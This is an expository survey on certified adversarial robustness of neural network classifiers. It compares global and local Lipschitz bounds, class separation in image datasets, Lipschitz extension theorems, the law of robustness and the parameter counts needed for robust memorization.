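# The capacity cost of global Lipschitz constraints compared with smoothness near the data

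## Global and local Lipschitz bounds, and what counts as capacity

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Together with the network's scores, it can be used to prove that input changes below a certain size cannot alter a prediction. Engineers can limit this rate over the whole input space or only near the data. A common objection to limiting it over the whole space is that this wastes the network's capacity on regions that contain no data.

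The interest in slopes began with a weakness of image classifiers, which compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, with independently finding that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip the prediction. These changes are called adversarial perturbations. Their size is usually measured by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each pixel, and this norm applies below unless another is named.

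Many defences against such perturbations worked only until somebody designed a better attack. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that many of the defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 proved inadequate soon after the acceptance announcement. A certificate is a radius, computed from the network, within which no perturbation changes the prediction, so a better attack cannot invalidate it.

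### From slope to certificate

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, define the global and the local constant with one formula, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of distinct points $u$ and $v$ in a set $S$:

$$L_S=\sup_{u\neq v\text{ in }S}\;\frac{\|f(u)-f(v)\|}{\|u-v\|}.$$

If $S$ is the whole domain of $f$, this is the global Lipschitz constant. If $S$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around one input $x$, it is the local Lipschitz constant at $x$. The local constant cannot exceed the global one, because it covers fewer pairs of points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the constant is the steepest slope, or the largest norm of the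 gradient.

A Lipschitz bound is any computed number that is provably at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice people use bounds, most often the product of the layers' norms. The guarantees below still hold when a bound replaces the constant, but the certified radius shrinks by a factor equal to the ratio of the bound to the constant.

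Take a classifier with two classes that outputs one score $f(x)$ and predicts the class from its sign. Let $L$ be its global constant and let $\delta$ be any perturbation with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. By the definition of $L$,

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le L\|\delta\|\le \epsilon L.$$

The prediction can change only if the score moves from $f(x)$ to zero, a change of $|f(x)|$. A perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $\epsilon L$, so if $|f(x)|>\epsilon L$, the classifier is stable at $x$ within radius $\epsilon$. This certifies any radius below $|f(x)|/L$.

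This argument compares $x$ only with points at most $\epsilon$ away, so the local constant over that ball does the same job. There is a catch, which Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, built into their theorem: a slope measured inside a ball of radius $R$ proves nothing about points outside it. In the two-class case their certificate is

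$$\min\left\{R,\;\frac{|f(x)|}{L_R(x)}\right\},$$

where $L_R(x)$ is the local constant over the ball. One may then choose the $R$ that makes this number largest. A bigger ball raises the cap but may take in steeper terrain.

With more than two classes, the margin takes the place of $|f(x)|$. For an input of class $y$ and a vector of scores $F(x)$, the margin is

$$m(x)=F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x),$$

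and a positive margin means that the prediction is correct. Suppose that $F$, as a vector-valued function, has constant $L$. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the whole score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to split it evenly, lowering the score of class $y$ by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$ and raising one rival's by the same amount. The lead over that rival shrinks by $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$. So the prediction holds within radius $\epsilon$ whenever

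$$m(x)>\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this version. Luo and colleagues give the general factor $2^{1-1/p}$ for $p$-norms, which equals $\sqrt{2}$ at $p=2$. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the slope of each difference $F_y-F_j$ directly, which can give a larger radius. For a linear classifier, their radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. The prediction must be correct as well as certified because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows stability, not correctness, and a confidently wrong prediction can have a certified radius too. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a prediction can be stable even if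 no one can prove it.

Neither the margin nor $L$ means much alone. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, which leaves the certificate unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to rebut the idea that limiting the constant to 1 makes a classifier weak. Dividing the scores of any network $g$ with constant $L$ by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions, accuracy and resistance to attack. The limit restricts the classifier only when the scores at the data must also reach a certain size, and the ratio of the margin to $L$ measures that requirement.

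Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a seemingly large margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Two classifiers on a line

Put one data point at $-1$, with a negative label, and one at $+1$, with a positive label. Consider

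$$f(x)=\tanh(100x),$$

a curve that sits almost exactly at $-1$ on the left, shoots up near zero, and sits almost exactly at $+1$ on the right. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 100, so its global constant is 100. At both data points $|f|$ is practically 1. The global certificate is $1/100$, a radius of about 0.01.

A local bound on the ball of radius 0.5 around $+1$ covers only the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, where the steepest slope is about $10^{-41}$. The ratio $|f(1)|/L_R(1)$ is far larger than 0.5, so the local certificate is capped at the ball's radius, 0.5. Enlarging the ball raises the certificate to about 0.97, beyond which the ball includes too much of the steep part of the function. The true distance from each point to the decision boundary is 1, so the local analysis is nearly exact here, while the global one is off by a factor of 100.

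Hein and Andriushchenko had this shape in mind when they argued against global Lipschitz constants. They held that an ideal robust classifier is roughly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so a global constant would reflect only the sharp changes, as it clearly does for $f$.

But consider

$$g(x)=x.$$

It has the same sign as $f$ everywhere, so it makes the same prediction for every input. Its global constant is 1 and its score at each data point has size 1, so its global certificate has radius 1. No classifier could achieve a larger radius at both points, because the points are 2 apart. Balls of radius greater than 1 around them would overlap, and some input would need both labels.

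The steep part of $f$ lies where there are no data, and $g$ removes it without losing accuracy by spreading the climb from $-1$ to $+1$ evenly across the gap. This makes $g$ less flat than $f$ near the data, with a slope of 1 at each data point, where the slope of $f$ is practically zero. A function can therefore get a certificate either by being flat at the data or by climbing gently between the classes. For these two points, a global limit on the slope rules out $f$ but doesn't reduce accuracy, because $g$ is available.

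The example is deliberately easy. It has two points in one dimension, and we can read the exact constants off the formulas. A network that classifies photographs has many high-dimensional inputs, and we can't read its exact constants off a formula.

### What "capacity" can mean

Huang and colleagues, who proposed training networks with a separate local Lipschitz bound for each example, make the claim under test. They write that the usual global bound has to hold for all inputs, including inputs far away from each other, and is often loose. They argue that constraining it during training over-regularizes the network, making it simpler than the task requires, and "reduces network capacity". As a result, they say, clean accuracy is considerably lower than with standard or adversarial training.

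The complaint combines two faults, that the bound is global and that it is loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already tried to measure them separately. Leaving out the constant factor, the quantities line up as

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{bound}}}\le\frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{global}}}\le\frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{local}}}\le\text{smallest adversarial perturbation}.$$

In a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the three estimated gaps were factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. By these estimates, knowing the true global constant would have enlarged the certificates about fortyfold, and then using the local constant would have enlarged them by another 13 per cent. When training included a penalty that took the bound into account, the factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

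The group estimated both true constants by searching for large gradients, which can only underestimate them. If the search missed a steep region far from the data, some of the factor of 40 is a real difference between the global and local constants. Still, the results suggest that comparing a local bound with a global one may mostly mean comparing a tight calculation with a crude one. Hein and Andriushchenko found their local bounds to be up to eight times smaller than global ones, but the global figures were also computed bounds, so the eightfold gap combines looseness in the bounds with the real difference between the constants. In the example on the line, a bound forty times too high would cut the certificate of the same function $g$ from 1 to 0.025.

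"Capacity" is also ambiguous. It can mean at least three things that a constraint might reduce, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The constraint may reduce capacity by excluding functions, in the sense that some data admit an accurate and robust classifier but none with a small enough global constant. Excluding particular functions is not enough, since losing $f$ did no harm while $g$ remained. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when classes are well separated, a locally Lipschitz function can classify accurately and robustly, which leaves open whether a global limit would be too strict. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved that if local constants certify a finite set of points, another function makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them with its global constant, which generalizes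 the exchange of $f$ for $g$. These results concern classification. In regression, the output values themselves matter and can't be rescaled freely, and Béthune and colleagues grant that limiting the slope there obviously reduces expressive power.

Even if a suitable function exists, it might need more parameters than the network has. In the one-dimensional example, one weight is enough for either function, 100 inside the tanh or 1 for the straight line. With many points in many dimensions, the number of parameters becomes a serious concern. The function that Leino and colleagues construct starts from a Voronoi tessellation, which divides space into cells, each holding the locations nearest to one data point. Its score grows with the distance to the nearest wall between cells of different labels. There may be a very large number of such walls, and proving that the function exists doesn't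 establish how many weights are needed to represent it. Smoothness near the data might take far fewer parameters to represent than smoothness everywhere, even if both are possible.

Finally, capacity can mean the accuracy that training reaches under a computable bound on the Lipschitz constant. An optimizer needs a bound it can evaluate quickly at every step, and that bound may exceed the allowed limit even when the network's true constant does not. Leino and colleagues warn that training may not find the function their theorem proves to exist, and that the computed bound may be too loose to certify that function even if its true constant would suffice.

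A loss of accuracy is easier to measure than to explain. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Compared with ordinary weight decay, their method lowered clean accuracy from 98.31 to 96.38 per cent but raised accuracy under a strong attack of size 0.5 from 20.98 to 55.11 per cent. The median certified radius exceeded 0.029. With a modified architecture and a required radius of 0.1, the median rose above 0.08 and clean accuracy fell to 86 per cent. The looseness of the bound and the change of architecture may each explain part of that drop, but robustness itself may also require some loss of accuracy. As the group observe, a constant function becomes the optimal solution if the required radius is large enough, and a tighter bound would not change that.

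Huang and colleagues base their complaint on accuracy reached in training, so it applies most directly to this last meaning of capacity. It does not show that a small global Lipschitz constant excludes good classifiers, or that representing them takes more parameters.

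## Whether a global bound excludes any accurate and robust classifier

On some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, whatever its Lipschitz constant. Suppose two differently labelled inputs are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of each, so a classifier that is correct and stable at radius $\epsilon$ on both inputs would have to give that point both labels. Leino and colleagues prove this as a lemma. A classifier can therefore be correct and stable at radius $\epsilon$ on a whole set of points only if their separation (the distance between the closest inputs of different classes) is more than $2\epsilon$. If that much separation is also enough for a classifier certified by its global Lipschitz constant, then an accurate and robust classifier exists under a global bound whenever one exists at all.

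### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes). For each training and test image, they found the closest training image of another class. They measured distance in the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest of these distances beside the attack radius that experiments typically use.

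| Dataset | Smallest test-train distance | Smallest train-train distance | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack radius. The margin is smallest in SVHN, where the distance is 0.094 and twice the radius is 0.062. The distance is nearly seven times the radius in CIFAR-10 and 36 times the radius in Restricted ImageNet.

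The SVHN figures exclude three of the 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same picture, labelled 1 and 5, and the third is very noisy. The Restricted ImageNet figures exclude three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two others that are very noisy. With the duplicates left in, the separation would be zero and no classifier could fit every label.

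The measurements give only a lower bound on separation in the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than the maximum-norm distance, so the Euclidean separation for CIFAR-10 is at least 0.212 and probably much larger. Leino and colleagues test CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.141, which requires a separation of more than 0.282, and the lower bound is too small to confirm that CIFAR-10 meets this requirement.

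### A classifier made of distances

Write $X_i$ for the set of all inputs of class $i$, and suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues give class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,X_i)}{r},$$

where $\operatorname{dist}(x,X_i)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of the class. A small score means that the class is near, so the classifier predicts the class with the smallest score.

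At a data point $x$ of class $y$, the score $f_y(x)$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Now move to a point $x'$ at most $r$ away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a class cannot change by more than the distance travelled, so

$$|f_i(x)-f_i(x')|\le\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,x')}{r}\le 1.$$

The score of class $y$ is still at most 1 and the others are still at least 1, so $y$ keeps the smallest score, though there can be a tie at a distance of exactly $r$. The classifier is right on every data point and stable within radius $r$. This is their Theorem 4.2, which holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

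The group describe $f$ as locally Lipschitz, with constant $1/r$ in a ball of radius $r$ around each data point. But the first inequality above holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, so each score has a global Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. That global constant is enough for the certificate, because the difference between two scores is at least 2 at a data point and changes at a rate of at most $2/r$, which certifies every radius below $r$. Leino and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that local smoothness is sufficient for well-separated data and global smoothness is unnecessary, but the proof also establishes global smoothness with the same constant.

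With two classes, a single score does the job:

$$f(x)=\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,X_-)-\operatorname{dist}(x,X_+)}{2r}.$$

For one data point at $-1$ and one at $+1$, $r$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $f(x)=x$ between the points, with constant values of $-1$ to the left and $+1$ to the right. Between the points, this is the straight line that replaced the steep tanh curve in the earlier example.

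To write this function down, one must know where all the members of each class lie. Using only the training images instead gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each input the label of the closest training image. The distances in the table show that a test image is far from the training images of other classes, but it may be even farther from those of its own class, so the rule may still misclassify it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions while their measurements are about samples, so perfect accuracy on all future images doesn't follow.

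They also trained standard networks with the test images included, to check whether such networks can represent a robust solution. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100 per cent clean accuracy and 99.99 per cent accuracy under attack at radius 0.031, and the figures for MNIST and SVHN were nearly as high. The group knew that this is not evidence about generalization. It does suggest that the networks are flexible enough to fit a robust solution, but withstanding an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, and the experiment did not measure the networks' global Lipschitz constants.

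### Exchanging local certificates for a global one

Theorem 3 of Leino and colleagues generalizes the earlier example, in which a straight line replaced the tanh curve. If a two-class classifier $f$ satisfies $|f(x)|>\epsilon L_\epsilon(x)$ at every point $x$ of a finite set $S$, then some classifier $g$ with global Lipschitz constant $L_g$ makes the same predictions on $S$ and satisfies $|g(x)|>\epsilon L_g$ there.

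For the proof, take the Voronoi cells of the points in $S$ and keep only the walls between cells whose points $f$ labels differently. Call these walls $B$ and let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. Then

$$g(x)=\pm\frac{d(x)}{\epsilon},$$

with the sign that $f$ gives to the point whose cell contains $x$.

To bound the slope of $g$, let $u$ and $v$ be any two inputs. If $g$ gives them opposite signs, the line segment between them crosses $B$ at some point $c$. Each input is at least as close to $B$ as to $c$, so $d(u)+d(v)\le\|u-v\|$. If the signs agree, $d(u)\le\|u-v\|+d(v)$, because one way to reach $B$ from $u$ is to go through $v$. In both cases $g$ changes by at most $\|u-v\|/\epsilon$, so $L_g\le 1/\epsilon$.

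It remains to show that the points of $S$ lie far enough from the walls. A location $b$ on a wall is equally far from the two points of $S$ on either side, and no other point of $S$ is closer. Those two points have different labels, so by the lemma they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and $b$ is more than $\epsilon$ from each. Every point of $S$ is therefore more than $\epsilon$ from every wall, so $|g| > 1$ on $S$, while $\epsilon L_g \le 1$.

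The argument uses only the labels of the original $f$ and the lemma, which requires $f$ to be stable at the points but does not require it to be smooth. So the exchange works for any classifier that is robust on a finite set, even if nobody can prove that it is robust. $S$ can also be part of the dataset. If local bounds certify 60 per cent of the test images at some radius, we can take $S$ to be those images, and some function certifies the same 60 per cent with its global constant. For a finite dataset, the highest certified accuracy that any function can reach is therefore the same with either kind of constant. With more classes, $g$ has one score per class, equal to $d(x)/\epsilon$ for the label of the cell containing $x$ and 0 for the rest.

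### Filling in the rest of the space

These constructions are instances of an older result about extending functions. Suppose we fix a value $v_i$ at each data point $x_i$, and no two values differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their points. In 1934 E. J. McShane gave a formula that extends the values to the whole space:

$$F(x)=\min_i\big(v_i+L\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

Each term has slope $L$, so their minimum $F$ is no steeper. At a data point $x_j$, the $j$-th term equals $v_j$ and the condition on the values ensures that no other term is smaller, so $F(x_j)=v_j$. With values of $\pm1$ and a separation of $2r$, the condition holds for $L=1/r$, and the global certificate at each data point is again $r$. A theorem that Mojżesz Kirszbraun published in the same year covers functions with several outputs, with the same constant, if input and output distances are both Euclidean.

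Any function that fits the data must already reach a certain slope, set by the data points and the values required at them. Extending the Lipschitz bound to regions without data does not require a steeper slope or rule out any set of values at the data points.

The required global constant depends on what the function must do near the data. A robust classifier needs only a constant prediction within a ball of radius $R$ around each point. If the score also had to stay exactly at $\pm1$ throughout each ball, it would have to change from one value to the other in the gap between balls, and the global constant would be at least $1/(r-R)$. With CIFAR-10's separation and an attack radius of 0.031, this bound is about 13.3 instead of 9.4, and it grows without limit as $R$ approaches $r$.

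### The signed distance to the boundary

One can also start from a decision boundary instead of data. A classifier's signed distance function gives each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, by the same argument that bounded the slope of $g$. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a function reproduces any two-class classifier whose label regions are closed sets, which on a bounded domain means that there is a gap between them.

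The certificate $|f(x)|/L$ is then exact, because $L$ is 1 and $|f(x)|$ is the true distance to the boundary. Rescaling a network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not change its certificates. The certified radius for the rescaled tanh curve is still only 0.01, compared with 1 for the signed distance to the same boundary.

A limit on the classifier's slope therefore does not limit the shape of its boundary. For example, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve. They also prove that if two classes are separated, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies them without error. The proof uses networks with MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, because these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain.

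Their analysis of learning from samples lets a 1-Lipschitz function make a prediction only where its score is at least $m$ away from zero. Such functions can produce every possible labelling of a set of points exactly when the balls of radius $m$ around the points don't overlap. By the midpoint argument, classifiers that are stable at radius $m$ need essentially the same spacing to do this, whether or not their slope is limited.

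### Why 1-Lipschitz networks looked weak

If the functions exist, the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks for low accuracy needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a label $y=\pm1$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(y\,\tau f(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the temperature $\tau$ is normally left at 1. An unconstrained network that fits its training data can bring this loss towards zero by making its scores, and with them its Lipschitz constant, ever larger. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, because its scores at two points cannot differ by more than the distance between them. With a low $\tau$ the loss is almost a straight line in $yf(x)$, so training favours a high average score, even if some points end up on the wrong side.

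An extreme example places two classes of 20 points each on a line, one at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The 1-Lipschitz function with the best average loss rises by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second, then can fall by at most 1 before the pattern repeats. It therefore climbs overall, and a single threshold on it classifies at most 52.5 per cent of the points correctly. The signed distance function is also 1-Lipschitz and classifies all 40 points correctly with a robustness radius of at least 0.5, so the poor accuracy comes from the loss rather than the Lipschitz bound.

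Raising $\tau$ moves the optimum towards accuracy. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. Another reached 99.96 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with random labels in place of the real ones. These results are good evidence that a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not prevent a network from fitting complicated labels. They do not show that the networks have large certificates, and in the group's CIFAR-10 experiments the settings that raised clean accuracy eventually lowered robust accuracy.

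### Where the argument stops

These are all existence proofs, so the earlier doubts about network size, training and loose bounds remain. Writing down the signed distance to the best possible boundary also requires knowing that boundary in advance.

In regression, a global slope limit can exclude a good fit that a local limit would allow. Suppose a model must reproduce the values of $\tanh(100x)$, not only its sign. The values at $-0.02$ and $+0.02$ are about $-0.96$ and $+0.96$. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can change by only 0.04 between these points, so it must miss at least one value by about 0.94. If the limit applied only within 0.005 of each point, the function could match both values exactly by staying flat near the points and jumping in between.

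If inputs with different labels occur within $2\epsilon$ of each other, no classifier can be both correct and robust at all of them, so replacing a global bound with a local one does not help. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a distribution with such overlap to argue that robustness may conflict with accuracy. One feature is the label itself, occasionally flipped, and the others are drawn from normal distributions whose means differ slightly between the classes. Yang and colleagues reply that these normal distributions overlap, so the classes are not separated, and that the result applies only to perturbations at least as large as the distance between the means.

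Béthune and colleagues show that a 1-Lipschitz function can come arbitrarily close to the most accurate boundary between overlapping classes, but its scores near the boundary must be small. With the loss held fixed, these small scores can worsen the fit. In one of their experiments, each class was a mixture of two Gaussians containing 90 and 10 per cent of its inputs. The trained network fitted the smaller groups when the loss temperature $\tau$ was high, but treated them as noise when it was low. Multiplying $\tau$ by ten has the same effect on the loss as allowing a slope ten times steeper, so a tight slope limit at a fixed temperature excludes the better fit.

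## Parameters needed for smoothness everywhere and for stability around training points

The distance-based classifiers that make a global bound harmless in principle are large. Their formulas contain every training point, which takes about $nd$ numbers for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. A network that only has to label each point correctly can be far smaller, so smoothness everywhere might take more parameters than stability around the training points.

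Mathematicians have mostly studied global smoothness and stability around training points separately. Laws of robustness give the number of parameters that a small global Lipschitz constant requires, and the best-known figure is $nd$ for $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Work on robust memorization gives the number a network needs to fit every training label and keep the prediction constant in a ball around each training point, and the smallest figure is about $\sqrt n$. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, these figures are about 47 million and 245. But they refer to very different radii, so the difference between them is not the number of extra parameters needed for smoothness far from the data.

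### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured the first such law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with random labels $\pm1$, and networks with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit such labels. They conjectured that any network that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/k}$, so keeping the constant small would take roughly one neuron per data point. In their experiments, the largest gradient they found stayed about the same as $d$ grew when the network had $n$ neurons, but grew roughly like $\sqrt d$ when it had $10n/d$ neurons.

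Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions to below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. A neuron in a two-layer network has about $d$ weights, so $p\approx kd$ and the formula agrees with the conjecture. With $p\approx n$, which is about what a generic model needs to fit the labels at all, $L$ must be of order $\sqrt d$. Bringing $L$ down to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many.

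The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on it. Precisely, the value of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by $t$ or more with probability at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Uniformly distributed points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and so do Gaussian points with a typical length of 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, but Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold for them with a smaller effective dimension in place of $d$.

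The law also applies only if the labels contain noise and the model fits part of it. Without noise, the model class might contain a smooth function that fits all the data, and no lower bound on the size of the class could hold. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law need not apply to a model whose training stops once its error reaches the noise level.

Finally, the parameters may be at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$, and a small change in them must change the output only slightly. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a single real number of unlimited size could serve as an index into a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with enormous parameters that violates the law. For networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary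 weights* (2026) removes the restriction but weakens the bound by a logarithmic factor.

### Why small models cannot be smooth

The proof bounds the probability that a single function $f$, with Lipschitz constant $L$ and chosen before the data are drawn, fits random labels. The average value of $f$ is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels $+1$ and $-1$. By isoperimetry, $f$ takes that label's value at a random point with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. About half of the $n$ training points have that label, and the points are independent, so $f$ fits all of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

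If the model class contains $M$ functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

$$M e^{-nd/L^2}=\exp\!\left(\log M-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

The probability that any of $M$ $L$-Lipschitz functions chosen in advance fits the noisy labels is tiny unless $\log M$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A model with $p$ real parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter settings approximates them all, and the logarithm of the number of settings is about $p$ times a logarithmic factor. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the law of robustness. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a function's training error can fall below the noise level only if its values correlate with the noise, which is just as unlikely for any function chosen in advance.

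In a network with $D$ layers, the logarithmic factor grows with $D$ and the bound weakens to $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. The dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays polynomially bounded. Globally constrained training usually keeps this product small, so adding layers barely weakens the bound for such networks.

The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on the sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability if $n$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at each point, with height equal to the point's label, and add the bumps up. If each bump falls linearly to zero at a distance of $1/2$, no two bumps overlap and the slope is at most 2 everywhere. The bumps are specified by the positions and labels of the points, which are $n(d+1)$ numbers, so about $nd$ parameters are enough to keep the slope below a constant.

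With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto a fixed subspace of $p/n$ dimensions, so that each point takes only $p/n$ numbers to describe. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the bumps must be narrower and steeper by the same factor, and $L$ is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. This works as long as the subspace has at least about $\log n$ dimensions.

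In this construction, the function is zero outside the bumps, however far from the data, so it needs no extra parameters to be smooth in empty regions.

### Between the samples or far away

The theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant over the whole space, but its proof applies isoperimetry only to the values of $f$ on the support of the data distribution, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. The parameter requirement therefore does not come from regions far from the data. Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on the support and is arbitrarily steep elsewhere. McShane's formula extends the values on the support to a function with constant $L$ everywhere. Isoperimetry applies to this extension, and since the extension equals $f$ on the data, the rest of the proof is unchanged.

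A model that is too small must therefore be steep between two inputs in the support, even if it is allowed to be steep far from the data. For Gaussian data, whose support is the whole space, the argument works with any fixed set that contains all the training points with high probability, such as a thin shell around the unit sphere. Bubeck and colleagues stated their original conjecture for the Lipschitz constant on the sphere alone. They also imagined a more general law that would depend on the set of inputs where the model has to make predictions.

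The support is still much larger than the neighbourhoods of the training points. Sixty thousand balls of radius 0.1 cover practically none of a sphere in 784 dimensions. The law is therefore about smoothness between samples. The proof cannot use the balls around the training points instead of the support, because it fixes each function before drawing the data, and the balls depend on the data.

There is no similar law for the average slope either. Bubeck and Sellke remark that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. For example, in a network from Bubeck and colleagues, each neuron is active only on a small cap of the sphere around one training point. The output rises to the required label within each cap and is zero everywhere else. The caps cover an exponentially small share of the sphere, so the average squared gradient is tiny even though every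 training point sits on a peak. With fewer parameters, such peaks can be much steeper with little effect on the average. A low average slope over the data distribution therefore doesn't guarantee stability at the training points.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends the law from squared error to a wider family of losses and lists local Lipschitz constants as an open question. Work on robust memorization instead constructs networks that satisfy the local requirement.

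### Robust memorization with ReLU networks

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count the parameters that a ReLU network needs to fit any $n$ separated points and keep the prediction constant within a radius $\mu$ of each. The count depends on the robustness ratio $\rho$, which is $\mu$ divided by half the distance between the closest differently labelled points. They can use a ratio because rescaling the data changes both distances by the same factor, and the network can undo the rescaling in its first layer. The ratio must be below 1 so that the balls of radius $\mu$ around differently labelled points don't overlap.

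Leaving out logarithms and about $d$ parameters for connecting the inputs, the following numbers are enough:

$$p\approx\begin{cases}\sqrt n & \text{if }\rho\le\dfrac{1}{5n\sqrt d},\\[2mm] n\,d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2} & \text{if }\dfrac{1}{5n\sqrt d}<\rho\le\dfrac{1}{5\sqrt d},\\[2mm] n\,d^{2}\rho^{4} & \text{if }\rho>\dfrac{1}{5\sqrt d}.\end{cases}$$

A ReLU network needs about $\sqrt n$ parameters merely to fit $n$ arbitrary labels, so robustness is free at the smallest ratios.

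The networks begin by projecting the points onto $m$ dimensions. A projection never enlarges a ball, but it can shrink the distances between points to somewhat less than $\sqrt{m/d}$ of their original length. Kim and colleagues prove that some projection keeps balls with different labels apart if $\rho\le\tfrac25\sqrt{m/d}$. When $\rho$ is small, $m$ can be as low as about $\log n$.

The network then divides the low-dimensional space into grid cells, computes a whole number for each cell and looks up the label for that number. The lookup uses an earlier construction by Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, which memorizes $n$ labels with about $\sqrt n$ parameters. If the balls are tiny, one shift of the grid places every ball well inside a cell. If they are somewhat larger, no single shift works for all of them, so the network processes the points in groups and shifts the grid separately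 for each group.

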